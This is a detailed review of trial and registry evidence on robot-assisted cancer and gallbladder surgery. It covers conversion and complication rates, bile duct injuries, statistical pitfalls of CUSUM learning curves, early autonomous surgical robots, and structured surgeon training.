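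Surgeons converted 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1%) and 28 of 230 laparoscopic ones (12.2%) to open surgery. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), so robotic surgery might have cut the odds of conversion by as much as two thirds or raised them by as much as a fifth. Complications during and after surgery and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. Robotic operations took 37.5 minutes longer on average.

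ROLARR was too small to settle its main question, partly because its planners overestimated how often surgeons would convert laparoscopic operations to open surgery. They expected a rate of 25% and wanted enough patients to detect a halving of it. The actual rate was 12.2%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 350 patients per group, and ROLARR had about 235. Detecting the difference that Jayne and colleagues observed would take about 850 per group.

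The surgeons were also less practiced with the robot than with laparoscopy. To take part, a surgeon needed 30 earlier keyhole operations for rectal cancer, but only ten had to be robotic. The median patient's surgeon had done about 91 laparoscopic and 50 robotic operations. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, estimated how the comparison changed with robotic experience. The odds ratio for conversion was 0.97 (practically no difference) for a surgeon with 30 earlier robotic operations, 0.56 with 50 and 0.27 with 100. More laparoscopic experience made no noticeable difference.

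The researchers planned this analysis in advance, but it is based on only 47 conversions, and the interval for the most experienced surgeons runs from 0.08 to 0.84. Experience was also not assigned at random. General skill is unlikely to explain the pattern, because each surgeon used both methods, but the surgeons with the most robotic operations may have worked with more practiced robotic teams.

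The later REAL trial admitted only surgeons who had completed their learning curve. Eleven experienced Chinese hospitals randomized 1,240 patients, and the analysis included 1,171. The main outcome was the return of cancer in or near the pelvis within three years. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) reports that this occurred in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after laparoscopic surgery, or one fewer recurrence for every 42 patients. The groups differed by only about 14 recurrences, so the hazard ratio of 0.45 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.22 to 0.92. After three years, 87.2% of the robotic group and 83.4% of the laparoscopic group were alive without cancer. Overall survival was 94.7% against 93.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

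Patients in the robotic group also reported better urinary and sexual function on questionnaires, but patients who knew which operation they had received may have let that influence their answers. The pathologists who examined the tissue did not know which operation each patient had received.

### Why ROLARR and REAL reached different verdicts

The results of REAL and ROLARR hardly conflict on conversion, which was ROLARR's main outcome. Surgeons in REAL converted 1.7% of robotic and 3.9% of laparoscopic operations, according to *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*, a review from August 2026. That gives an odds ratio of about 0.43, well inside ROLARR's confidence interval. The review attributes REAL's statistically significant result to the trial's larger size and the location of the tumors.

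REAL accepted only patients with tumors within 10 centimeters of the anus. ROLARR accepted patients with tumors up to 15 centimeters away, and about 15% of its patients were due to have an operation on the upper rectum, which straight instruments reach more easily. If the robot mainly helps in tight spaces, including these patients would have reduced its average benefit. ROLARR's results for men, who have a narrower pelvis, fit this idea, since their conversion rate was 8.7% with the robot and 16.0% without it. Among women it was 6.7% with the robot and 4.1% without it. But the evidence that the effect differed between the sexes was weak (p = 0.09).

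The cancer results are harder to compare. Jayne and colleagues' report covered six months, too short to judge recurrence, while half the patients in REAL were followed for at least 43 months. Silva-Vaz and colleagues note that longer follow-up of ROLARR has not shown a clear cancer benefit. ROLARR was probably too small to show one, since detecting a difference between 1.6% and 4.0% takes about 740 patients per group, three times as many as it had.

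Surgeons' experience, tumor location, outcome and follow-up all differed between the two trials, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. REAL is good evidence that robotic surgery can reduce recurrence when experts perform it in busy hospitals. All 11 of its hospitals were experienced centers in one country, so it is unclear whether the same is true elsewhere.

Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 randomized trials in which robotic surgery cut the risk of conversion by 47%. However, the meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference in four complications: leaks from the rejoined bowel, urinary retention, wound infections and abdominal abscesses.

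### Complications in other cancer operations

Researchers have also run randomized trials of robotic surgery on the bladder, stomach, uterus and pancreas. In the RAZOR trial, Parekh and colleagues (2018) assigned 350 US patients with bladder cancer to robotic or open removal of the bladder. Ojima and colleagues (2021) compared robotic with laparoscopic stomach removal in 241 Japanese patients. In Finland, Mäenpää and colleagues (2016) compared robotic with laparoscopic surgery in 101 women with endometrial cancer, which begins in the lining of the uterus.

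Two trials compared robotic with open surgery for removing the head of the pancreas, a long operation in which surgeons must rejoin the pancreas, bile duct and intestine. PORTAL included 268 patients at seven Chinese hospitals, according to cancer.fr's *Robotic versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy (PORTAL)*. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis of Robotic Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy (DIPLOMA-2)* gives results for 170 robotic and 98 open operations from the international DIPLOMA-2 trial.

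Grade II in the table means that a complication required drug treatment, and grade III that it required a procedure.

| Trial | Operation | Compared with | Complications counted | Robotic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Rectal cancer | Laparoscopic | Grade II or higher, 30 days | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Ojima and colleagues | Stomach removal | Laparoscopic | Grade II or higher | 8.8% | 19.7% |
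| Mäenpää and colleagues | Endometrial cancer | Laparoscopic | Major, after surgery | 22% | 10% |
| RAZOR | Bladder removal | Open | Any | 67% | 69% |
| PORTAL | Pancreatic head | Open | Grade II or higher | 23.5% | 34.4% |
| DIPLOMA-2 | Pancreatic head | Open | Grade III or higher, six months | 56.5% | 55.1% |

Complication rates vary far more between trials than between the two arms of any one trial. Even for the same operation, DIPLOMA-2 reported a higher rate than PORTAL, although it left out milder complications. Longer follow-up, sicker patients or more thorough recording may explain some of the gap. A hospital's complication rate for robot-assisted surgery therefore means little unless the hospital also states the operation, how it defines a complication and how long it followed patients.

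Only the differences in REAL and in the stomach trial are statistically significant, and both were secondary results. Ojima and colleagues designed the stomach trial to compare infections inside the abdomen, which did not differ significantly between the groups. In the Finnish trial, surgeons converted five laparoscopic operations and no robotic ones to open surgery, but major complications after surgery were more common in the robotic group. Each group had about 50 women, so the difference in complications could be due to chance.

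RAZOR was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers fix beforehand. After two years, 72.3% of the robotic surgery group and 71.6% of the open surgery group were alive without cancer progression. The margin was 15 percentage points, so robotic surgery could have counted as non-inferior even if its results had been noticeably worse. The confidence interval extended to a disadvantage of 9.6 points for robotic surgery.

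PORTAL used the same approach for recovery time. Patients counted as recovered once they could eat, move about and control their pain without injections, and had no active abdominal infection. With each patient's recovery time capped at 40 days, the average was 12.1 days after robotic surgery and 16.0 days after open surgery. The complication result is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 10.9 percentage points runs from about 22 points in favor of robotic surgery to 0.2 points against it. One patient died within 90 days in the robotic group and three in the open group.

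The surgeons in PORTAL had passed their learning-curve thresholds and converted only four of 132 robotic operations, according to ReachMD's *Robotic Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy in the PORTAL Trial* (2026). Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, was a collaborating sponsor of the trial, according to DecenTrialz's *Robotic Versus Open Pancreaticoduodenectomy for Pancreatic and Periampullary Tumors*.

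In DIPLOMA-2, fewer patients had a significant leak of pancreatic fluid after robotic surgery than after open surgery (23.5% against 35.7%), but more died within six months (9.4% against 5.1%). The confidence interval for the difference in deaths runs from about two fewer per 100 patients with the robot to ten more. The trial is therefore not good evidence that the robot increases deaths, but it doesn't rule out a serious increase. *From Open to Robot-Assisted Pancreatoduodenectomy* reports more leaks with the robot in EUROPA, a European trial with 80 patients.

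Concern about deaths has a precedent in LEOPARD-2, a trial of laparoscopic surgery on the pancreatic head that the same review describes. The trial stopped early because 10% of laparoscopic patients died within 90 days, compared with 2% after open surgery. A later Chinese trial with 656 patients found similar mortality with the two methods. LEOPARD-2 had only 99 patients, so the discrepancy between the trials may be partly due to chance, but it would be unwise to assume that a technique is as safe when newly trained surgeons use it as when experts do.

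### Smoother operations and worse survival in cervical cancer

Complication rates can also miss the most important harm. Surgeons treat early cervical cancer by removing the uterus and the surrounding tissue. By the 2010s many did this through small incisions, because patients bled less and went home sooner. The LACC trial assigned 631 women to minimally invasive or open surgery, and the two groups had similar complication rates.

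*LACC Trial*, the final analysis by Ramirez and colleagues (2024), found that 85.0% of the minimally invasive group and 96.0% of the open group were alive without cancer after four and a half years. Overall survival was 90.6% and 96.2%, respectively. A hospital that tracked only blood loss, length of stay and 30-day complications would have concluded that the minimally invasive operation was at least as good.

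The reason is still uncertain. Surgeons have suggested that the instrument used to move the uterus spreads tumor cells, or that cells escape when the surgeon opens the vagina inside the gas-filled abdomen. Both explanations would also apply to robotic surgery. But only about 16% of the minimally invasive operations in LACC were robotic, too few to assess robotic surgery separately. RACC, a Swedish-led trial, is designed to compare robotic with open surgery directly, with recurrence-free survival at five years as its main outcome.

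LACC shows that surgeons have to test survival separately for each cancer, rather than infer it from a low complication rate or a good result in another organ. It does not show that keyhole surgery is bad for cancer patients in general, since REAL found fewer recurrences with the robot than with laparoscopy.

### What pooled studies add

Even the larger trials have too few patients to compare rare outcomes such as deaths soon after surgery. Ricciardi, Seshadri-Kreaden and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this in *The COMPARE Study*, a meta-analysis of 230 studies of cancer operations with the da Vinci robot. They found fewer complications within 30 days after robotic surgery than after laparoscopic or open surgery, and fewer conversions to open surgery than with laparoscopy.

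Pooling studies makes estimates more precise and covers more hospitals than any single trial, including hospitals that would never qualify for REAL. But most of the 230 studies were not randomized. If surgeons tend to choose open surgery for patients with large tumors or scarred abdomens, robotic surgery will look safer than it is, and adding more such studies will narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias. The bias could also make robotic surgery look less safe than it is, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

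A meta-analysis of this kind is most convincing where its randomized and non-randomized studies agree. For rectal cancer, both kinds of study show that surgeons convert fewer robotic operations to open surgery. The claim that robotic surgery causes fewer complications overall has weaker support because the trials above had mixed results.

COMPARE also covers only the period around the operation, so it would not detect the kind of harm that LACC revealed. Several of its authors were employees of Intuitive, which is a reason to look closely at which studies and outcomes they included. Those choices can shift a pooled result even if the calculations are correct, which other researchers can check against the published studies.

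### Robots that operate on their own

Surgeons controlled the robot in all these trials. They still control operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). The evidence on robots that choose their own movements comes mostly from tests on animal tissue and artificial organs.

The best-known experiment used SRT-H, a system that Ji Woong (Brian) Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues developed and described in July 2025. It controls a da Vinci robot with two neural networks. Every three seconds, one network uses recent camera images to produce a verbal instruction, such as to place the second clip or move the right arm to correct an error. The other turns the instruction into about two seconds of motion. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that both networks were trained to imitate about 17 hours of recordings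 of humans operating on tissue from 34 pigs.

The researchers tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The 17-step task was to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. Medical Brief's *AI surgical robot performs gallbladder op autonomously* (2025) reports that SRT-H succeeded on all eight without human intervention, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a separate comparison, it took 41% longer than an expert surgeon.

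SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the 95% upper bound for zero failures, 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31). Counting the 136 steps instead of the eight gallbladders does not reduce the uncertainty about the whole task. It gives an upper limit of 2.2% per step, and a robot that fails at 2.2% of steps will fail at least once in 31% of 17-step procedures. To bring the limit for the whole task down to 0.2%, roughly the rate of serious bile duct injury after conventional keyhole surgery, SRT-H would need about 1,500 successes in a row.

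Those successes would also have to come from realistic conditions. SRT-H operated on tissue outside the body, which does not bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and the experiment could not detect injuries that appear days later. The robot's ability to correct itself is promising because small errors are inevitable in surgery. Its planning network picked the right correction only 70% of the time, but the robot completed every procedure, perhaps because it could reassess the situation three seconds later.

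Later work has taken on different tasks. *SutureBot* (2025) introduced a benchmark for autonomous suturing, which it describes as a much more dexterous task than SRT-H's. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained as a surgical assistant. The surgeon points to a piece of bowel, and the robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to take hold of the other end, and pulls it taut.

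Mazza and colleagues' robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial bowel under familiar conditions. Two general-purpose robot models trained on the same demonstrations never completed the task, and one made erratic movements that the researchers considered dangerous. On pig bowel outside the body, which was not in its training data, the team's robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, a failure rate of 20% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 48%). The team also tried the robot during surgery on live pigs but described those attempts only qualitatively.

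## How complication rates fall with practice

The surgeons in REAL and PORTAL had completed their learning curves before they treated any trial patients. A learning curve is the change in results as a person, team or institution gains experience with a technique. When a hospital first buys a robot, its surgeons are still learning to use it, and their first patients may face risks that those trials could not measure. The apparent length of a learning curve depends on which outcome researchers follow, and sometimes on little more than how they plot it.

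### How researchers estimate a learning curve

The simplest method is to plot results against case number, or to compare a surgeon's first cases with later ones. Regression fits a line or curve to the same data and can allow for differences between patients. Another popular method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which began as a tool for factory quality control in the 1950s. It keeps a running total of the differences between observed and expected results. For complications, the total after case i is

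Sᵢ = Σ (xⱼ − p₀), summed over cases j = 1 to i

where xⱼ is 1 if case j had a complication and 0 if it did not, and p₀ is the accepted complication rate. Suppose that p₀ is 10% and a surgeon has two complications in the first ten cases. The total is then 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. Twenty clean cases lower it by 20 × 0.1 = 2, to −1.0. The line climbs while complications are more frequent than 10% and falls while they are less frequent, so its slope matters more than its height.

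The surgeon in this example may not have improved. A surgeon whose true complication rate stays at 10% has a 26% chance of at least two complications in the first ten cases, and a 12% chance of none in the next twenty. Over all 30 cases, such a surgeon would have two or fewer complications 41% of the time.

A chart needs a rule for distinguishing real changes from chance. It should also account for each patient's risk, because a complication is less surprising in a frail patient than in a healthy one. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, described a chart that does both, the risk-adjusted CUSUM. It weighs each result against the patient's predicted risk and signals once there is enough evidence that the failure rate has changed. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, used simulations to compare it with a common alternative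 that plots expected minus observed deaths, and found that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better.

### A peak that needs no learning

Many surgical papers use a different version, which adds up the differences between each operating time and the surgeon's own mean. These differences cancel out, so the total must end at zero. If the early operations are slower than average, the plotted line has to rise and then fall, and authors often describe the peak as the end of the learning curve.

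A single difficult patient can produce such a peak. Suppose a surgeon does ten operations that all take 200 minutes, except that the third takes 300 because of scar tissue. The mean is 210 minutes. The running total is −20 after two cases, rises to 70 after the third, and then falls by 10 with each case until it reaches zero. The plot peaks at case three even though the surgeon did not improve.

When a surgeon does improve, the peak still doesn't show when the improvement ended. If each of n operations is b minutes shorter than the one before, the total after case i is

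Sᵢ = b × i × (n − i) / 2

which is always largest halfway through the series. A study of the first 50 cases would conclude that the surgeon became proficient at case 25, and a study of the first 100 would put it at case 50.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, found this effect in the robot's records of hernia repairs by 1,486 surgeons. They divided the surgeons into four groups by how quickly they had completed their first 20 cases. The groups' curves peaked between cases 14 and 20 when the analysis included 50 cases per surgeon, and between cases 29 and 39 when it included 100 cases from the same surgeons. The researchers all worked for Intuitive Surgical, which might prefer short learning curves, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind their criticism.

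The plot also doesn't show whether a surgeon is fast or slow. In *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al* (2022), Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner pointed out that adding 30 minutes to every operation would leave the plot unchanged. They recommended fitting a statistical model to the raw times instead. The surgeons they were criticizing had divided a series of keyhole lung operations into three phases of learning. In *Reply to Rakovich et al* (2022), Dimitrovska, Chu and Li defended the method as the most commonly used tool for the purpose, but that doesn't answer the mathematical objection.

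*Robotic‐assisted laparoscopic ureteral reimplantation using the LUAA technique*, published in August 2026, still divides such a curve into four phases, ending in "mastery." *A novel training program*, a study of rectal surgery, applies the same subtraction to failures, using each surgeon's own failure rate as the target, so the line ends at zero whether a surgeon fails in 30% of cases or 3%. By contrast, *Perioperative Outcomes and Learning Curve for Robotic Liver Resection* checked its curve against the individual cases. The curve had several apparent phases, although operating time had no association with case order. One extreme came from an operation in which the surgeon also removed a kidney, and which took 540 minutes, compared with a mean of 270.

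### Robotic gallbladder removal in Medicare patients

Gallbladder removal is the most informative case of robotic adoption because it is common, surgeons already had a safe keyhole method, and its most feared technical error, injury to the duct that carries bile from the liver to the intestine, is well defined. Kalata and colleagues counted only injuries severe enough that surgeons had to connect the patient's bile ducts to the small intestine within a year. In their Medicare data, robotic operations grew from 211 in 2010 (0.1% of gallbladder removals) to 6,507 in 2019 (5.2%).

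The gap described earlier, 0.7% against 0.2%, narrowed to 0.4% against 0.2% when the analysis used the instrumental variable, which accounts for some unrecorded differences between patients. Overall complication rates within 30 days were nearly equal (20.5% and 20.6%).

Without the instrumental variable, the unrounded difference is 0.49 percentage points, or about 123 additional injuries among the 25,084 patients who had robot-assisted surgery (95% confidence interval about 90 to 156). The instrumental-variable estimate is 0.20 points, or about 50 additional injuries (95% CI about 10 to 90).

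Both numbers rely on an estimate of what would have happened if the same patients had had laparoscopic surgery. The first is right only if no unrecorded difference put the robotic patients at higher risk, and the second only if regional differences in robot use work like random assignment. The second also assumes that the result holds for every robotic patient, including any who were not candidates for both operations. Neither calculation separates the effect of the robot from the effect of surgeons' inexperience with it.

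Part of the estimated excess may arise because robotic operations were more often planned rather than urgent, and the main model did not adjust for this. When Kalata and colleagues analyzed planned and urgent operations separately, the difference was 0.81 points for planned operations and 0.16 for urgent ones. Together, these differences imply about 95 additional injuries, 69 of them in planned operations.

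The result for planned operations is hard to interpret because the data include only patients the hospital admitted or kept for observation. They leave out people who went home the same day after an uneventful operation, whereas a patient with a serious injury is much more likely to stay and be counted. The comparison would be biased if the share of patients going home the same day differed between robotic and laparoscopic surgery.

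### How much practice surgeons needed

Critics of these findings argued that the robot might be safe once surgeons had learned to use it. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, using Medicare records of 4,443 surgeons. They used regression to estimate the injury rate at each level of robotic experience and compared it with the national laparoscopic average. The rate fell with practice, but a surgeon would need to do between 300 and 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the laparoscopic average. Over ten years, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten.

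The evidence that most surgeons had little practice is much stronger than the evidence for how much they needed. The study covered 15,145 robotic patients, or about 3.4 per surgeon. At an injury rate of 0.7%, the curve would be based on roughly 100 injuries, few of which can have come from surgeons with hundreds of robotic operations. Sheetz and colleagues also had to estimate each surgeon's total experience by scaling up their Medicare cases using the hospital's share of Medicare patients. That estimate will be wrong for surgeons whose patients are younger or older than the hospital's average.

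Surgeons with good early results may also be more likely to continue. The curve would then fall as less successful surgeons dropped out, even if nobody improved. On the other hand, some surgeons had done robotic cases before their first recorded Medicare case, which Sheetz and colleagues note would make the learning curve look shorter than it is.

The hospital data are consistent with a long learning curve but don't establish one. The injury rate was 0.6% in the quarter of hospitals that did the most robotic gallbladder removals and 1.1% in the quarter that did the fewest. The rate for laparoscopic removals was 0.2% in both groups. The estimate for the least experienced hospitals is very uncertain, and even the hospitals that did the most robotic removals had more than twice the injury rate with the robot as with laparoscopy.

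The relative gap in injury rates between robotic and laparoscopic surgery did not close as the robotic technique spread, although both rates fell during the decade. In 2019, 29 of the 6,507 robotic patients (0.45%) had an injury, about three times the rate among laparoscopic patients (138 of 97,427, or 0.14%). New surgeons were continually taking up the robot, so the national average for robotic surgery could stay high while individual surgeons improved.

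Feedbagel's *Study* summarizes a later analysis of nearly 380,000 Medicare patients from 2020 to 2023. The robotic share of operations rose from 9.2% to 22.4%, and patients who had robotic surgery still had more than twice the risk of an injury that needed surgical repair. Surgeons' learning could explain the fall from about three times the risk to somewhat over two, but the evidence is weak because the patients and the statistical methods may also have changed.

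### Whether sicker patients explain the gap

*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, described earlier, covered 737,908 Medicare patients who had surgery between 2010 and 2021. The researchers used 60% of the patients to build a score that predicted complications, repeat operations and readmissions, then divided the other 40% into three equal groups by score. From the lowest-risk group to the highest, the injury rate rose from 0.47% to 1.03% with robotic surgery and from 0.15% to 0.33% with laparoscopic surgery. Even low-risk robotic patients had a higher estimated rate than high-risk laparoscopic patients, although the confidence intervals for those two rates overlap.

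The ratio between robotic and laparoscopic surgery was 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11 in the three groups, most likely because the statistical model used a single ratio for everyone. Each group's confidence interval is about as narrow as the interval for all the patients together (2.34 to 3.91), although a third of the patients should give a noticeably wider one. If the model did use a single ratio, the study shows that the gap remains after adjustment for recorded risk, but not that it is equally large in easy and difficult patients.

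Besides lacking information on inflammation, the risk score may have put some patients in the high-risk group because of the bile duct injury itself. Its candidate predictors included length of stay and number of procedures, both of which an injury can increase.

The available records suggest that the robotic patients in Medicare were not the harder cases. In their table, Sheetz and colleagues report that 77.9% of the robotic patients had an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 88.0% of the laparoscopic patients, although they write that diagnoses were more severe in the robotic group.

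### Studies that found no gap, or the reverse

Nathnael Woldehana and colleagues used commercial insurance claims from 2016 to 2021 to match 35,037 robotic patients with acute gallbladder disease to the same number of similar laparoscopic patients. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2025), 0.37% of the robotic group and 0.39% of the laparoscopic group had a bile duct injury. Major complications were more common with the robot (8.37% against 5.50%). This is almost the opposite of the pattern in Medicare, where overall complications were equal but bile duct injury rates differed.

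The study is large enough to detect the Medicare effect. With groups of this size, the confidence interval for the difference in injuries runs from about 0.11 points in favor of the robot to 0.07 points against it. This excludes an increase of 0.49 or even 0.20 points. *A retrospective study of laparoscopic, robotic-assisted, and open emergent/urgent cholecystectomy* (Campbell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a different hospital database for 2017 to 2020 and also found no difference in bile duct injuries.

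The Mayo Clinic study found fewer injuries with the robot. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) covers 23,513 patients who had surgery in the Mayo system between 2014 and 2025. Injuries occurred in 23 of 3,515 robotic operations (0.65%) and 204 of 19,998 laparoscopic ones (1.02%). For patients with acute inflammation, the researchers adjusted for surgeons' case volume and position on the learning curve, and for two measures that billing records lack: the Tokyo Guidelines, which grade how ill the patient is, and the Parkland scale, which grades how bad the gallbladder looks to the surgeon. The adjusted odds of injury in these patients were 71% lower with the robot, but the confidence interval was wide (22% to 93% lower).

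| Patients | Robotic operations | Injured, robotic | Injured, laparoscopic | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 2010–2019 | 25,084 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.62) |
| The same, instrumental variable | 25,084 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.36) |
| The same, urgent operations only | 16,621 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
| Commercial insurance, acute disease, 2016–2021 | 35,037 | 0.37% | 0.39% | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) |
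| Mayo Clinic, 2014–2025 | 3,515 | 0.65% | 1.02% | −0.37 (−0.72 to −0.02) |

Selection could explain part of the disagreement. Mayo surgeons used the robot more often when the gallbladder was badly inflamed, and if surgeons elsewhere did the same, studies without a measure of inflammation would be biased against the robot. But the selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference in Medicare. Suppose difficult gallbladders carry a 1% risk of injury and easy ones 0.1%, whichever method the surgeon uses. A laparoscopic rate of 0.2% then means that 11% of laparoscopic patients had difficult gallbladders. Selection alone would raise the robotic rate to 0.7% only if 67% of robotic patients had them. The 0.4% rate from the instrumental-variable analysis would require 33%, which is easier to believe.

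Differences in surgeons' experience could explain why the Medicare and Mayo results differ, even without selection. Kalata and colleagues measured results while thousands of surgeons tried a new technique, most of them only a few times. The Mayo study compares the two methods within one large hospital system, after adjusting for the surgeon's experience. The robot may be safer than laparoscopy when experienced surgeons use it, even if its rapid spread injured people.

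This does not explain the commercial claims, which come from many hospitals and from years when most robotic surgeons were beginners. But the patients in those claims all had acute disease, and the Medicare difference is also much smaller among urgent operations. The two confidence intervals just meet at 0.07 points. Younger patients may also be less vulnerable to a surgeon's inexperience.

The studies probably also counted different injuries. The laparoscopic injury rate was 0.2% in Medicare, 0.39% in the commercial claims and 1.02% at Mayo, and it is unlikely that Mayo's surgeons injured patients five times as often as the national average. The Mayo researchers graded injuries on a scale that includes minor leaks, while Kalata and colleagues counted only injuries that needed major reconstruction. Robotic surgery could reduce minor leaks and still increase severe injuries.

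The Medicare results remain good evidence that older patients had more severe injuries while surgeons were adopting the robot, though the excess could be well under 100 cases. There is much weaker evidence that an experienced surgeon endangers patients by using the robot. A randomized trial could settle this, but it would need about 11,700 patients per group to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from 0.2%, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

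### Operating time and complications

Operating time is easier to study than a rare injury because every operation provides a measurement. But surgeons may become fast well before their safety stops improving. *From practice to perfection* (Krantz Andersson, Oksanen and colleagues, 2025) tracked both speed and safety in 1,281 robotic hysterectomies for noncancerous disease that six surgeons performed at a Stockholm hospital.

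Operating time fell by about 0.64 minutes with each case up to the 50th, about 32 minutes in all, and then leveled off at around 100 minutes. Complications affected 18.6% of the patients, and the researchers placed the turning point for these at 150 operations. They conclude that experienced surgeons should accompany beginners until then.

The figure of 150 is uncertain. The paper's abstract describes a decrease that continued past case 150, but its regression table shows no clear trend before or after it. Up to case 150, the odds of a complication fell by an estimated 0.1% per operation. Compounded over 150 operations, this is a reduction of about 14%, but the confidence interval runs from a halving to an increase of about a third. After case 150, the estimated odds were flat or rose slightly. Only the change in slope is statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the researchers chose the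 turning point by looking at the same data, which makes a significant result more likely. The hospital also assigned more complex patients to the robot, and the mix may have become harder over time. The study is good evidence that operating time levels off early, but it can't show how many operations it takes to reach the lowest complication rate.

The contrast between efficiency and harm is clearer in pancreatic surgery. *Nationwide outcomes of 1000 robotic pancreatoduodenectomies across the four phases* (Emmen, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the first 1,000 robotic removals of the pancreatic head in the Netherlands, from 2016 to 2023. It grouped the operations by how many the hospital had already done, using cut-offs from earlier research.

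| Outcome | Cases 1–15 | Cases 16–62 | Cases 63–84 | After case 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 161 | 389 | 143 | 307 |
| Median operating time, minutes | 420 | 360 | 349 | 369 |
| Converted to open surgery | 21.7% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Repeat operation | 9.9% | 11.3% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Complication of grade III or higher | 39.8% | 38.8% | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 1.9% | 4.4% | 4.9% | 3.9% |

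Operating time fell by an hour after the first 15 cases, and conversions and repeat operations became less frequent. Major complications and deaths did not decrease. Deaths appeared to rise after the first group, but that group had only three, so the rise may be due to chance.

The complication rate may have stayed constant because surgeons took on harder cases as they gained confidence. The training program had advised them to avoid tumors that touched major blood vessels, but they relaxed this rule. Scans showed such contact in 11.4% of patients in the second phase and 21.5% in the last. A constant complication rate in harder cases would be an improvement. But the patients in each phase also came from a different mix of hospitals, because four of the 13 hospitals never got past case 15 and only six reached the last phase.

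Another explanation is that practice at the console has limited influence on some complications. After this operation, pancreatic fluid often leaks where the surgeon has joined the pancreas to the intestine, especially if the gland is soft and its duct narrow. Whether a patient then dies depends partly on how quickly the hospital recognizes and treats the leak. *Centre Versus Surgeon Volume in Pancreatic Surgery* (Annecchiarico, Loiaco and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that surgeons' experience mainly affects technical results, while the hospital's experience is more strongly associated with survival. The surgeon, the operating team and the hospital therefore each have a learning curve.

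Deaths did fall with practice in other data that the review describes. In a national study of health records, 3.9% of patients died after a surgeon's first robotic operations of this kind, compared with 0.92% after the surgeon had done between 19 and 71. As with gallbladders, surgeons whose patients died may have stopped doing these operations. Another study estimated mortality within 90 days for a hospital's first five minimally invasive operations on the pancreatic head. It was 7.5% if the hospital did five open operations a year and 4.4% if it did 50. The Dutch hospitals had to do at least 20 pancreatic-head operations a year, so their patients may have avoided some of the early danger seen elsewhere.

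### What structured training can be shown to change

If early patients bear the cost of learning, surgeons can try to do more of that learning beforehand. LEARNBOT, a European training program for robotic surgery on the pancreatic head, took this approach with 40 surgeons at 20 hospitals in 12 countries. None of the hospitals had done the operation with a robot before. Jones, Zwart and colleagues (2026), in *Pan-European Training Program for Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy (LEARNBOT)*, describe the steps:

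- Surgeons completed 26 exercises on a simulator and needed a score above 95% on 22 of them.
- They studied videos of the operation and visited an experienced surgeon to watch one.
- They practiced on artificial organs, joining the pancreas to the intestine at least four times and the bile duct to the intestine at least four times.
- An expert graded a video of this practice and decided whether they could continue.
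- An experienced surgeon, called a proctor, supervised each hospital's first robotic operation.

Each hospital trained at least two surgeons as a team, with one at the console and the other beside the patient. Stephen Pettitt's surgeon in Newcastle had far less preparation.

With each practice attempt, surgeons finished the join about 21 minutes faster, and their skill scores rose by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. In their last attempt at joining the pancreas, they still made a median of six errors, such as placing a stitch at the wrong depth or tearing tissue.

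The hospitals then operated on 486 patients, of whom 31.5% had major complications and 2.7% died in hospital or within 30 days. Surgeons converted 18.3% of the operations to open surgery, a high rate that Jones and colleagues attribute to caution. They found no higher rate of death or severe complications in the hospitals that converted more often.

Results changed little with experience after training. The major complication rate was 33.3% in the first 15 operations at each hospital and 29.9% in later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Conversions did not fall either. Bile leaks rose from 4.1% to 11.0%, perhaps because later patients were harder to operate on.

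Jones and colleagues also modeled how risk changed with the hospital's experience, adjusting for differences between patients. They label these curves CUSUM, but their methods section describes a regression, which avoids the problem of a total that must return to zero. The risk of a pancreatic leak declined with experience (p = 0.043), but none of the other five clinical outcomes showed a significant trend. If no risks had changed, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 26% of the time.

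The first patients did about as well as later ones, which could mean that training flattened the learning curve. The same pattern would appear if the operation has a high complication rate whoever performs it, or if surgeons chose easier patients at first. Most hospitals had also done too few operations to reach the later phases of the Dutch series. LEARNBOT had fewer major complications than an earlier Dutch program (31.5% against 44.4%) but nearly three times as many conversions, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether training flattened the curve.

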